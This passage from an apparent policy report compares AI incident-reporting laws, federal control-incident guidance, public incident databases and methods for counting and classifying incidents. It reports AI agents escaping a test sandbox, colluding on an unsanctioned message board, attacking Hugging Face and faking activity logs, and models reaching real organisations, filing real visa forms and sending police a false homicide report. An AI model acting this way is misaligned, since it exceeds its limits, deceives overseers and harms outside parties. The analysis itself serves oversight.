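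SB 53 does not say how the office should group the incidents or how much detail to give. Each developer's report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The first summary may therefore have little to aggregate. If only one or two companies have reported incidents, it may also be hard to describe one usefully without revealing whose it was.

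New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, and Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same one, but both give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the New York law would have tied reporting to critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said the new oversight body would issue annual reports.

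All three state laws put the duty to report on the companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is too narrow for New York, where the law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Developers often cannot see what happens when other people run "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack might not involve a frontier developer, in which case nobody would have a duty to report it.

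Matias and Zhang would base reporting on how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people deploy it, and would share the duty across the supply chain. That would catch more incidents but require reports from many businesses with little experience of investigating AI failures. California's threshold at least makes it easy to know who has to report.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

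The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers events that the state laws mostly leave out. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses the Trump administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the agent's task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

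A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

Anthropic had disclosed a good example earlier that month. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model or asked it to use the real site, so Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident. It caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it would not have met California's definition unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in the way SB 53 describes.

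In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm when it should not may cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security.

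If an attacker hides a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the guidance treats the agent's action as instructed. The attack may be a serious cybersecurity incident, but it is not primarily a control incident. Investigators need to find out where the instruction came from before they can classify the event, and that may take time.

The two definitions also differ on close calls. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information. Suppose an agent finds a working password for another company's server, and an engineer shuts the agent down just before it logs in. A security team could record this as a cybersecurity incident because the danger was imminent. A safety team could record the same event as a control near miss because the agent had not yet done anything significant.

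Even the agencies have not described control incidents consistently. In a press release four days after the date on the guidance, NSA (2026) said that control incidents occur when agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the guidance, an agent that disables its monitoring inside a closed test can cause a control incident even if nothing outside the test changes. A company that read only the press release might reasonably not count it. The guidance should carry more weight, but the discrepancy shows how easily companies could count different things.

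Severity scoring is even less settled. The guidance tells organisations to set their own criteria and scores for control incidents and near misses, and lists severity scoring as an area for future work. Organisations that follow the guidance carefully may therefore still score similar events differently.

### The White House reporting process

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force at the end of September 2026, alongside a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies. According to Hoefer, the task force told developers in early October to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage promptly. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force has no statutory authority, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that refused.

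The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of its vice-chairs, is responsible for building the reporting system. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems.

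That list is broader than the agencies' definition of a control incident. A user who jailbreaks a model has told it to misbehave, so the model's response would not count as "uninstructed". If the task force wants reports of both kinds, it will need separate categories for them.

Its approach to enforcement changed within a month. In October, the leaders of the task force warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. On 12 November, its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report serious security incidents, according to an unnamed official quoted in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The official said that the usual standards for regulatory action over cybersecurity incidents might be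 out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information.

There is a good argument for this. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what a company's engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. But federal agencies can only promise restraint in their own enforcement. A company might still worry that a state or a private litigant would use its report, and a 12-month promise may be too short to reassure it.

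On 3 December, the companies and the task force set deadlines for four central goals in other parts of the accord, including an end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Near misses, tests and internal use

The mandatory rules mostly don't cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm that has already happened. California's definition has one important exception, a deception category that can require a report before anyone is hurt. New York and Illinois have largely copied it. Only the voluntary federal guidance has a general category for near misses.

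Suppose an agent in training tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and a second safeguard blocks the attempt. Under the federal guidance, this is probably a near miss, which the company can choose to report. In California, the company must report it only if the agent used deception and the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI Act requires no report because the agent caused no serious harm.

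California would not require a report if the agent had behaved this way in a test designed to see whether it would deceive its developer, even if the deception had worked. This exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid testing for dangerous behaviour. But developers have to judge what each test was "designed" to elicit. An agent that deceives its monitors in an ordinary programming test falls outside the exception.

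SB 53 covers incidents that occur while a company is using a model internally, before any public release. So does the federal guidance, which applies to development, evaluation and use. Article 73 applies mainly to systems already on the European market, although providers must also report serious incidents they find when testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions. It would therefore not cover most incidents in a company's own laboratory.

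A company can comply with all of these rules and still have many near misses that no authority has seen. Even if New York or Illinois receives no reports in 2027, frontier models may still have caused trouble there.

### Does anyone have to combine the reports?

None of these regimes requires an authority to combine its reports with those of an authority in another country or state. The EU comes closest, because national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident reported under Article 73. The Commission also receives Article 55 reports through its AI Office, so it will eventually hold both sets. But neither article requires it to combine them or publish joint figures.

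California's Office of Emergency Services can choose to pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. SB 53 also lets the office accept a federal law or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict, even if reports under it do not go to the state. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but could leave gaps in California's annual summary unless federal agencies shared the reports with the state.

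The laws also give other countries no general right to hear about incidents that affect them. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California or the AI Office, the Australian government might not have heard about it any sooner.

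American agencies know that coordination is a problem. NIST held a workshop in May that more than 400 people attended. Its account, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work and says that developers, deployers and users need clearer responsibilities.

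## Why can incident reports from different sources not simply be added up?

Even if every authority and public database shared its AI incident reports, anyone who wanted a total would still have to decide which events count as incidents, which category each one belongs to, and how many incidents a single event makes. These are separate problems, because two registers can both list an event as an incident but put it in different categories, or put it in the same category but count it a different number of times.

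Public databases are the easiest place to see these problems, because few authorities have to publish the reports they receive.

### What the public databases collect

| Database | What it includes | Where the records come from | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | News reports and public submissions, which editors review | Several taxonomies from outside contributors |
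| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | Events that led to harm, plus "hazards" that could do so | News media | Incident or hazard, with an AI-generated explanation |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm, plus wider "issues" | News media and public submissions | Its own list of harms, including harms to the company involved |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents already in the AIID | The AIID | MIT's taxonomies of cause and of harm |

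The AIID counts an event as an incident on the basis of an allegation alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts potential harm, but the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote requires that the event "becomes public". If a company reported a failure to a regulator in confidence, it would not be an AIAAIC incident until it became public.

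The tenfold drug dose that the pharmacist corrected in time could enter the AIID as a near harm and, if a newspaper reported it, AIAAIC as an incident. The OECD's monitor could record it as a hazard, so a count of OECD incidents would leave it out.

AIAAIC sets out to record controversies as well as failures, so some of its entries have little to do with how an AI system behaved. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to two entries, one on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and one on waste from a Microsoft data centre, arguing that no AI application caused either. A reader interested in the environmental harms of AI would want both entries. They become a problem only when someone adds AIAAIC's total to that of a database that would have rejected them.

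Definitions can also change within one database. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", and its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. This is reasonable because nobody has settled what counts as AI, but it means that a rise in entries over several years may partly reflect new rules.

All four databases depend heavily on journalists. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice may never make the news. Combining the databases does little to correct this, since they all tend to miss the same events.

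In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) merged data from MIT, the OECD and AIAAIC into one collection of 9,705 news articles. They acknowledged that the sources define harm and incidents differently and that comparing them directly may introduce inconsistencies, but they combined them because all three record actual or potential harm from AI.

This was probably good enough for their purpose, which was to list the ways people respond to AI failures. They found descriptions of such responses in 6,893 of the articles. A response that appears in two articles about the same event still belongs on the list. But the collection can't show how common each response is without further work, because an event with 50 articles would count 50 times as much as an event with one.

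### Sorting by cause or by harm

Even if two registers contain the same events, their categories may not match, because some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by the harm they did.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy focuses on causes, recording what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure. It marks each label as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy classifies events by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment.

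The taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is about harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy also classifies harm, using seven broad domains such as privacy and security.

If a nurse had given the tenfold dose, the GMF label might be a fault in how the system read units of weight. MIT's causal taxonomy would class the incident as an unintentional act by an AI system after deployment, and CSET's would class it as harm to physical health. All of these labels can be correct for the same incident, so the counts under them cannot simply be added together. If one register lists 20 incidents under "biased training data" and another lists 15 under "financial loss", the total could be as high as 35,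 or as low as 20 if biased data caused all 15 losses.

Causes are usually harder to establish than harms. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic first attributed this to human error, saying that someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic later investigated the models' reasoning and found two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

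An analyst using MIT's causal taxonomy might therefore have recorded a human cause in the summer and an AI cause later. Both explanations may be true, because the misconfiguration gave the models the opportunity and their reasoning led them to use it. The harm, unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, was the same in both accounts.

The AIID hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the full database. Comparisons between categories can therefore mislead. For example, if volunteers have classified most of the incidents involving cars and few of those involving chatbots, physical injury will look more common than it is.

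According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), two CSET annotators independently classify each incident they take on, and colleagues then review their work. Their test of AI harm has four parts: an entity, a harm event or issue that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Some incidents in the AIID fail this test.

The MIT labels cover far more cases and came from an automated process developed by researcher Simon Mylius. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under safety failures and limitations, and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. A program can apply the same instructions to every case, which helps with comparisons, but it can also make the same mistake in hundreds of cases.

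Mylius's tool also rates severity in ten categories of harm based on CSET's. According to the AI Incident Database, the levels are not equivalent across categories. A 4 for financial loss is worse than a 3 for financial loss, but it isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Adding up a year's severity scores would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

### How many incidents was the Hugging Face attack?

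In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At first, people outside OpenAI believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In August, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

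| What somebody counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents, in the view of California's officials | 0 |
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Automated actions in the attack | More than 17,000 |

The last figure comes from Hugging Face's own account, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These totals don't contradict each other, but if one register counted attacks and another counted agents, this episode would add one to the first total and 700 to the second.

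Even a count of one depends on where the incident begins and ends. Wijk and colleagues looked at events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack. An editor could record these events as one long incident or as several.

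The attack would probably count as one incident under the federal definition of a control incident, which refers to an event in which "one or more" agents take uninstructed actions. This wording leaves unclear when the event ends. Sidhu and colleagues list that as an open problem, along with whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many.

California's count is zero because of how its law is worded. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

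The law's deception category makes this less clear-cut. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED wrote that it did. A stronger defence of the official view is that an incident in this category must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but that is a matter of judgement, and a different official might have counted an incident.

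### One notice to Brussels

After OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, the Office found the company's documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that the Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October that the Office had sent such requests but did not name the companies.

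People dispute not only whether the attack fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, but also whether the Act covers it at all. The Act exempts research and testing that companies do before putting a model on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say this exemption puts OpenAI's test out of the Office's reach. The counterargument is that a test stops being just a test when it damages another company's systems, and no court has ruled on the question.

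An official count may therefore include an event that a company reported voluntarily but leave out a similar one. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A count of formal reports would include Hugging Face but not RubyGems, a difference that would reflect OpenAI's filing decisions as much as the seriousness of the two events.

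*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The answers will be hard to compare without an agreed unit, because the same events can defensibly be counted as six incidents, three or one. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models reached real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The OECD's monitor put all three into a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

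### Do the visa forms count as a control incident?

An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The case is a useful test of the federal category because the harm was so slight. Definitions based on harm, such as the "effects-based" one in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), are hard to apply to it. Whether an event is a control incident depends instead on what the agent did and what its operator had told it to do.

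The model's action was probably uninstructed. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing the agents as "acting on their own". Although Anthropic had asked for a completed visa form and got one, the request applied only to the practice copy, and the guidance covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones.

It is less clear whether the action was "significant". A company could reasonably call the episode trivial, since the department had processed none of the applications. But an operator would never want an agent to file official documents with a government by accident, and a complete application in a real person's name could have caused real trouble. On balance the episode fits the category, but two careful companies could disagree.

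In Anthropic's tests, an agent also sent the police in Philadelphia a false report of a homicide. This is easier to call significant, since officers might spend time on a murder that never happened. The White House treated the episodes as important. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links them to the administration's demand that companies report such events, and *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) quotes a statement that disclosure is "not optional".

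The visa forms are also hard to count. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). A register could record 20 incidents (one per form), two (one per month), or one with a common cause. The best choice depends partly on what Anthropic knew. If nobody had noticed the May application, it makes sense to treat all 20 as one undetected fault. If someone had noticed it and the fix had failed, the August applications should have a separate entry, because a single entry would hide the failed fix.

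### Counting harms instead of entries

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework, SORT, to make such choices explicit. An analyst using it must write a precise question before counting anything. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to be counted and T is the timeframe.

The Hugging Face attack can be counted by agents or by companies. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in its hacking tests attacked an outside company in July 2026. In a count of AI model hosts that another company's agents broke into that month, Hugging Face would add one. Both counts are legitimate, and anyone reading the results can see why they differ.

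The framework also separates the number of database entries from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues tested it on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and an AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many harms each described.

Two entries were found for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025, 12 entries were found, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of entries grew sixfold, but the estimated number of harms grew at least 5,000-fold. Of the 12 entries, six were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the 10,014 harms in the lower estimate must have come from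 a few entries about large groups.

The 5,000-fold increase in a year is not a credible measure of how much the harm grew, because a company's decision to publish a statistic can easily cause a jump like this. Mengesha and colleagues use database totals only as a lower bound on harm and look for other evidence to estimate the true level. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts cannot agree.

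The framework also compares harm with exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. Suppose the number of harmful conversations rises from 1,000 to 1,500 while the number of relevant conversations doubles. Total harm has risen by half, but harm per conversation has fallen by a quarter. This pattern is called "mitigating". If harm per conversation had also risen, the pattern would be "escalating", which calls for an urgent response. The pattern is "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" when neither is growing.

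To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate a factor, *u*. If the estimate is 1,000 and *u* is 3, the true value should lie between about 333 and 3,000 with 95 percent probability. A computer then draws many possible values for harm and exposure in both years and counts how often each pattern appears. It treats changes of less than about 5 percent as flat and leaves those cases unclassified.

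Trends can be more reliable than totals, but only if the share of events captured stays constant. If a database captures 5 percent of harmful events every year, its total is far too low, but that total will still double when harm doubles. If journalists become more interested and the database captures 10 percent the next year, harm will seem to double even if it has stayed the same. New reporting laws will cause the same problem in official figures, because companies will report events they previously kept to themselves.

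SORT handles vague definitions and inconsistent units well, at least for analysts who can look at individual records, but it cannot show whether entries in two databases describe the same event.

### When several registers hold the same event

Suppose a developer, a regulator and a public database have registers of 60, 50 and 30 events. The registers use the same definition, and none of them contains duplicates. If no event appears in more than one register, there are 140 distinct events. If the developer's register includes every event in the other two, there are only 60. Without a way to match the records, we can only say that the number of distinct events lies between 60 and 140.

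In general, the number of distinct events is at least the size of the largest register and at most the sum of them all. To find the exact number, someone has to measure the overlaps. Suppose the developer and the regulator share 20 events, the developer and the database share ten, and the regulator and the database share five. Suppose also that five events appear in all three registers, and so are part of each of those overlaps. The calculation is:

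140 − (20 + 10 + 5) + 5 = 110

Subtracting the overlaps removes the five events common to all three registers one time too many, so the last step adds them back. A government that simply added the registers together would overcount events by 30, or about 27 percent. The error would probably be worst for famous incidents, which are the most likely to appear in every register.

The same limits apply to the real databases. In September 2024, the AIID contained 759 incidents and AIAAIC contained 1,009, according to Agarwal and Nene. If neither listed any incident twice, the two together held between 1,009 and 1,768 distinct incidents. The AIID's editors had already matched reports within their own database, grouping more than 3,500 of them into those 759 incidents.

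Matching records between the AIID and AIAAIC would be laborious. Agarwal and Nene compared the databases against a proposed standard of 26 public fields and found only five in both: an identifier, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Each database assigns its own identifiers, so they can't be used to match records. Editors choose their own titles, and the date may be hard to determine for an event that lasted several weeks. Only AIAAIC has a field for the country, and only the AIID has one for the people harmed.

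Someone could still match many cases by hand, especially well-known ones. But matching reports by developer and month could merge separate events. Anthropic's three incidents all involved the same developer and similar tests within a few months, so a program might merge them into one. A more cautious program might count two articles about the same break-in as separate events.

A shared identifier would solve most of this, much as the loan number does for banks under Footnote 16. Whoever first recorded an event could give it a code, and every later report would include it. This would be easier when one report leads to another, such as when a hospital alerts a developer, than when two organisations discover the same event independently. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so each could have opened a record under a different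 code. Someone would then need the authority to link the two records.

Good matching also allows a rough estimate of how many events all the registers missed, based on the overlap between them. If two registers hold 60 and 50 events and share 20, the second contains a third of the events in the first. If it also contains a third of all events, its 50 events imply a total of about 150. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the registers find events independently, which is unrealistic for databases compiled from the same newspapers. They will share more events than chance would produce, so the estimate will be too low.

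### One taxonomy or several?

Governments could avoid many of these problems by making everyone use the same taxonomy. Analysts could then remove duplicates and add up the totals for each category, and companies could train their staff on a single set of rules. Banks have agreed on shared categories for their losses, which suggests that a common taxonomy may be possible.

The designers of a compulsory taxonomy have to choose which questions it will answer. A safety engineer wants to know why a model failed, and a health ministry wants to know how many patients it hurt. Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is useful for this reason. They think differences between definitions are more harmful, because a definition determines what companies have to report.

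A single taxonomy can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a taxonomy of AI techniques had been designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, most of today's incidents would fall under "other". Revising the categories keeps them useful but makes years harder to compare. Even small revisions can cause this problem. For example, the AIID's page on MIT's domain taxonomy describes 23 subdomains, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24.

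The alternative is to let each register keep its own categories and publish a mapping, a table showing which categories in one taxonomy correspond to which in another. This works well when several narrow categories fit inside a broad one. If a hospital records eight burns and five fractures, a national register can count them as 13 physical injuries, which loses some detail but keeps the total exact.

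Mappings between causes and harms are rarely so neat. Suppose one register records 30 incidents of faulty output and 20 of misuse, and another sorts incidents into physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. According to the mapping, faulty output can lead to physical harm or financial loss, and misuse can lead to financial loss or loss of privacy. Someone who has only the totals can conclude that there were:

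- between 0 and 30 incidents of physical harm
- between 0 and 50 of financial loss
- between 0 and 20 of loss of privacy

An analyst might split each category evenly and report 15, 25 and 10. The only basis for these figures is the decision to split evenly, so their precision is misleading. Converting the figures back would not help either, because the analyst cannot tell from a total for financial loss how much of it came from misuse.

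Reducing the cases to totals loses this information, so the individual records should be kept. A reviewer with access to all 50 records could read each one and assign a harm category directly, using the mapping to save time by ruling out unlikely categories. But companies may be unwilling to share full records, and a short report may not contain enough detail to classify the harm. California's minimum report, for example, has only four items.

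It is probably best to standardise the facts and allow several ways of classifying them. Every register would use the same definition of an incident, the same rule for when one incident ends and another begins, and a shared identifier. It would also record the date, developer, deployer, AI system and the people or organisations affected. Authorities could then add a short compulsory list of harms for national totals, while engineers and researchers kept their more detailed taxonomies of causes.

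This would take more work than adding up the existing totals, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. A compulsory list of harms would also need a version number, so that readers comparing reports from 2027 and 2030 could tell whether the incidents had changed or only the categories.

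## What happens to the figures when classifications are overridden?

A register with clear definitions and no duplicates can still give a misleading total, because people may change classifications after entry. These changes can make the total more or less accurate, and the total alone does not show which.

### Four ways a count can change

Take the hospital with the AI dosing system. Its staff could change the month's count of serious incidents in four ways:

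- A reviewer finds that a pharmacist stopped a dose that the register lists as given, and changes the label from "serious" to "near miss". This is a correction, because the first label did not fit the facts.
- A patient's blood tests are missing, so a doctor estimates the severity of the harm from the nurses' notes. This is expert judgement on incomplete data. It fills a gap and replaces nothing.
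- An analyst knows that the register lists two incidents twice, and subtracts two from the monthly total without touching the records. This is a manual adjustment.
- A manager learns that the hospital must tell a regulator about any "serious" incident, and changes a grade to "moderate" although nothing new has come to light. This is an override made to avoid a consequence.

In a database that stores only the latest label, the reviewer's correction and the manager's override look the same. Motives can also be mixed. A reviewer who lowers a grade because the patient recovered within two days may have a sound medical reason and also be glad to avoid the paperwork. Rules on overrides therefore work better if they cover things an outsider can check, such as who made the change, what reason they gave and whether they stood to gain.

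BCBS 239 deals mainly with expert judgement and manual work. Paragraph 25 allows judgement in place of complete data only as an exception. Such judgement should not materially affect a bank's compliance, and an independent reviewer should be able to examine both the process and the criteria. Paragraph 38 accepts human intervention where a task needs professional judgement, but recommends automation for many other tasks. Under paragraph 39, banks should document all their aggregation processes, including automated ones, and describe how much each manual workaround matters to accuracy. For example, if an analyst subtracted two duplicates by hand, the bank should document the adjustment and propose how to reduce its impact.

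The Basel Committee's rules on credit ratings, rather than these paragraphs, cover what to do when someone disagrees with a classification that a model has already made.

### Overriding a borrower's rating

If their supervisors agree, banks can use their own models to grade borrowers by how likely they are to default. A better grade usually means the bank needs less capital for the loan, so its staff have a reason to prefer better grades.

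*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) describes the usual procedure for grading borrowers. A statistical model scores the borrower using facts such as its financial ratios, and a table converts the score into a proposed grade. A credit expert or committee then accepts the grade or replaces it. If they replace it, they must record both grades and their reasons. The override rate is the share of rating decisions in which the two grades differ.

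Banks allow overrides because models use only part of the available information. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of its rules that covers these models, requires human oversight for the same reason. It also sets several conditions:

- The bank must identify who is responsible for approving overrides.
- Someone who does not directly benefit from the loan must complete or approve the rating.
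- The bank must keep each borrower's rating history, with the dates, the key data and the person or model responsible.
- The bank must track the performance of overridden ratings separately.

Tracking performance means checking what happened to the borrowers. Suppose officers move 200 companies from a grade in which 5 percent default each year to one in which 1 percent do. If two default in the next year, the officers were probably right, but if ten do, the model probably was. A single default proves little, as Tasche points out, because it may be bad luck.

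This test would not work for most AI incidents. A credit rating is a forecast that later events can support or undermine, whereas an incident's severity rating usually describes harm that has already happened. The nearest substitute is to have a second person classify the same case independently.

The override rate is also hard to interpret by itself, because a high rate may mean that staff are evading the model or that the model is poor. Tasche proposes calculating a limit on the rate from how well the model separates borrowers who default from those who don't. A weak model needs more corrections, so its limit is higher. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to analyse their overrides every year and set numerical thresholds for the analysis.

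Staff can also improve a grade without overriding it. If a bank officer raises a borrower's sales figures, the model will produce a better grade. An AI company could do the same by changing "twelve customers affected" to "two" before a program grades the incident. The European Banking Authority's guidance, *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), distinguishes overrides of a model's inputs from overrides of its outputs, and the Basel Committee requires banks to monitor both. The Committee also forbids banks to choose between rating systems to reduce their capital requirements.

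Little published evidence shows how far overrides have distorted banks' totals. The Basel Committee did not single out overridden classifications when it explained slow progress on BCBS 239 in 2023. The ECB traced large miscalculations partly to manual adjustments, but these need not involve changing anyone's rating. The unauthorised model at Citi's British securities unit resembles choosing the wrong rating system, but analysts at Wells Fargo regarded it as a blunder.

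Tasche cites a 2012 study which found that widespread discretion by loan officers may not make ratings more accurate, although most of the banks studied were not subject to the Basel requirements. The argument for controlling overrides therefore rests more on the incentive to misuse them than on proven misuse.

### From a company's triage to a public database

AI companies have a similar incentive, because a lower grade may spare them from reporting an incident to a government. Companies will organise their reviews differently, but an imaginary case shows where a label can change. In it, a developer's agent deletes 40,000 shipping records belonging to a customer.

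1. On Monday, the engineer on call grades the incident "severe".
2. On Wednesday, the safety team restores all but 300 of the records from a backup and lowers the grade to "moderate".
3. On Friday, a lawyer concludes that the event is not a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act. She replaces "moderate" with "not reportable".
4. A month later, the customer tells a journalist. A public database lists the event as an incident, and a language model grades the financial loss from the news article.

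Everyone may have acted in good faith. The safety team had learned something new, and the lawyer may have read the Act correctly. But she was answering a different question from the engineer, so her answer belonged in a separate field. Writing it over the grade removed the incident from the company's count of moderate incidents. The company's engineers may use that count to decide what to fix.

The company does not report the case to any authority. Even if it did, the authority might see only the final grade. California's minimum report, for example, does not have to include earlier classifications.

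Programs can change labels too. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each event takes the most common classification among its news articles. For example, the monitor changes an event from an incident to a hazard if it classifies two of the event's three articles as being about a hazard. The label therefore depends partly on which articles the monitor has collected.

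### Cases that editors find hard to classify

Many labels change because the cases are ambiguous, not because of incentives. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents and identifies four recurring difficulties: unclear dates, repeated failures of the same system, harm spread across society, and missing facts.

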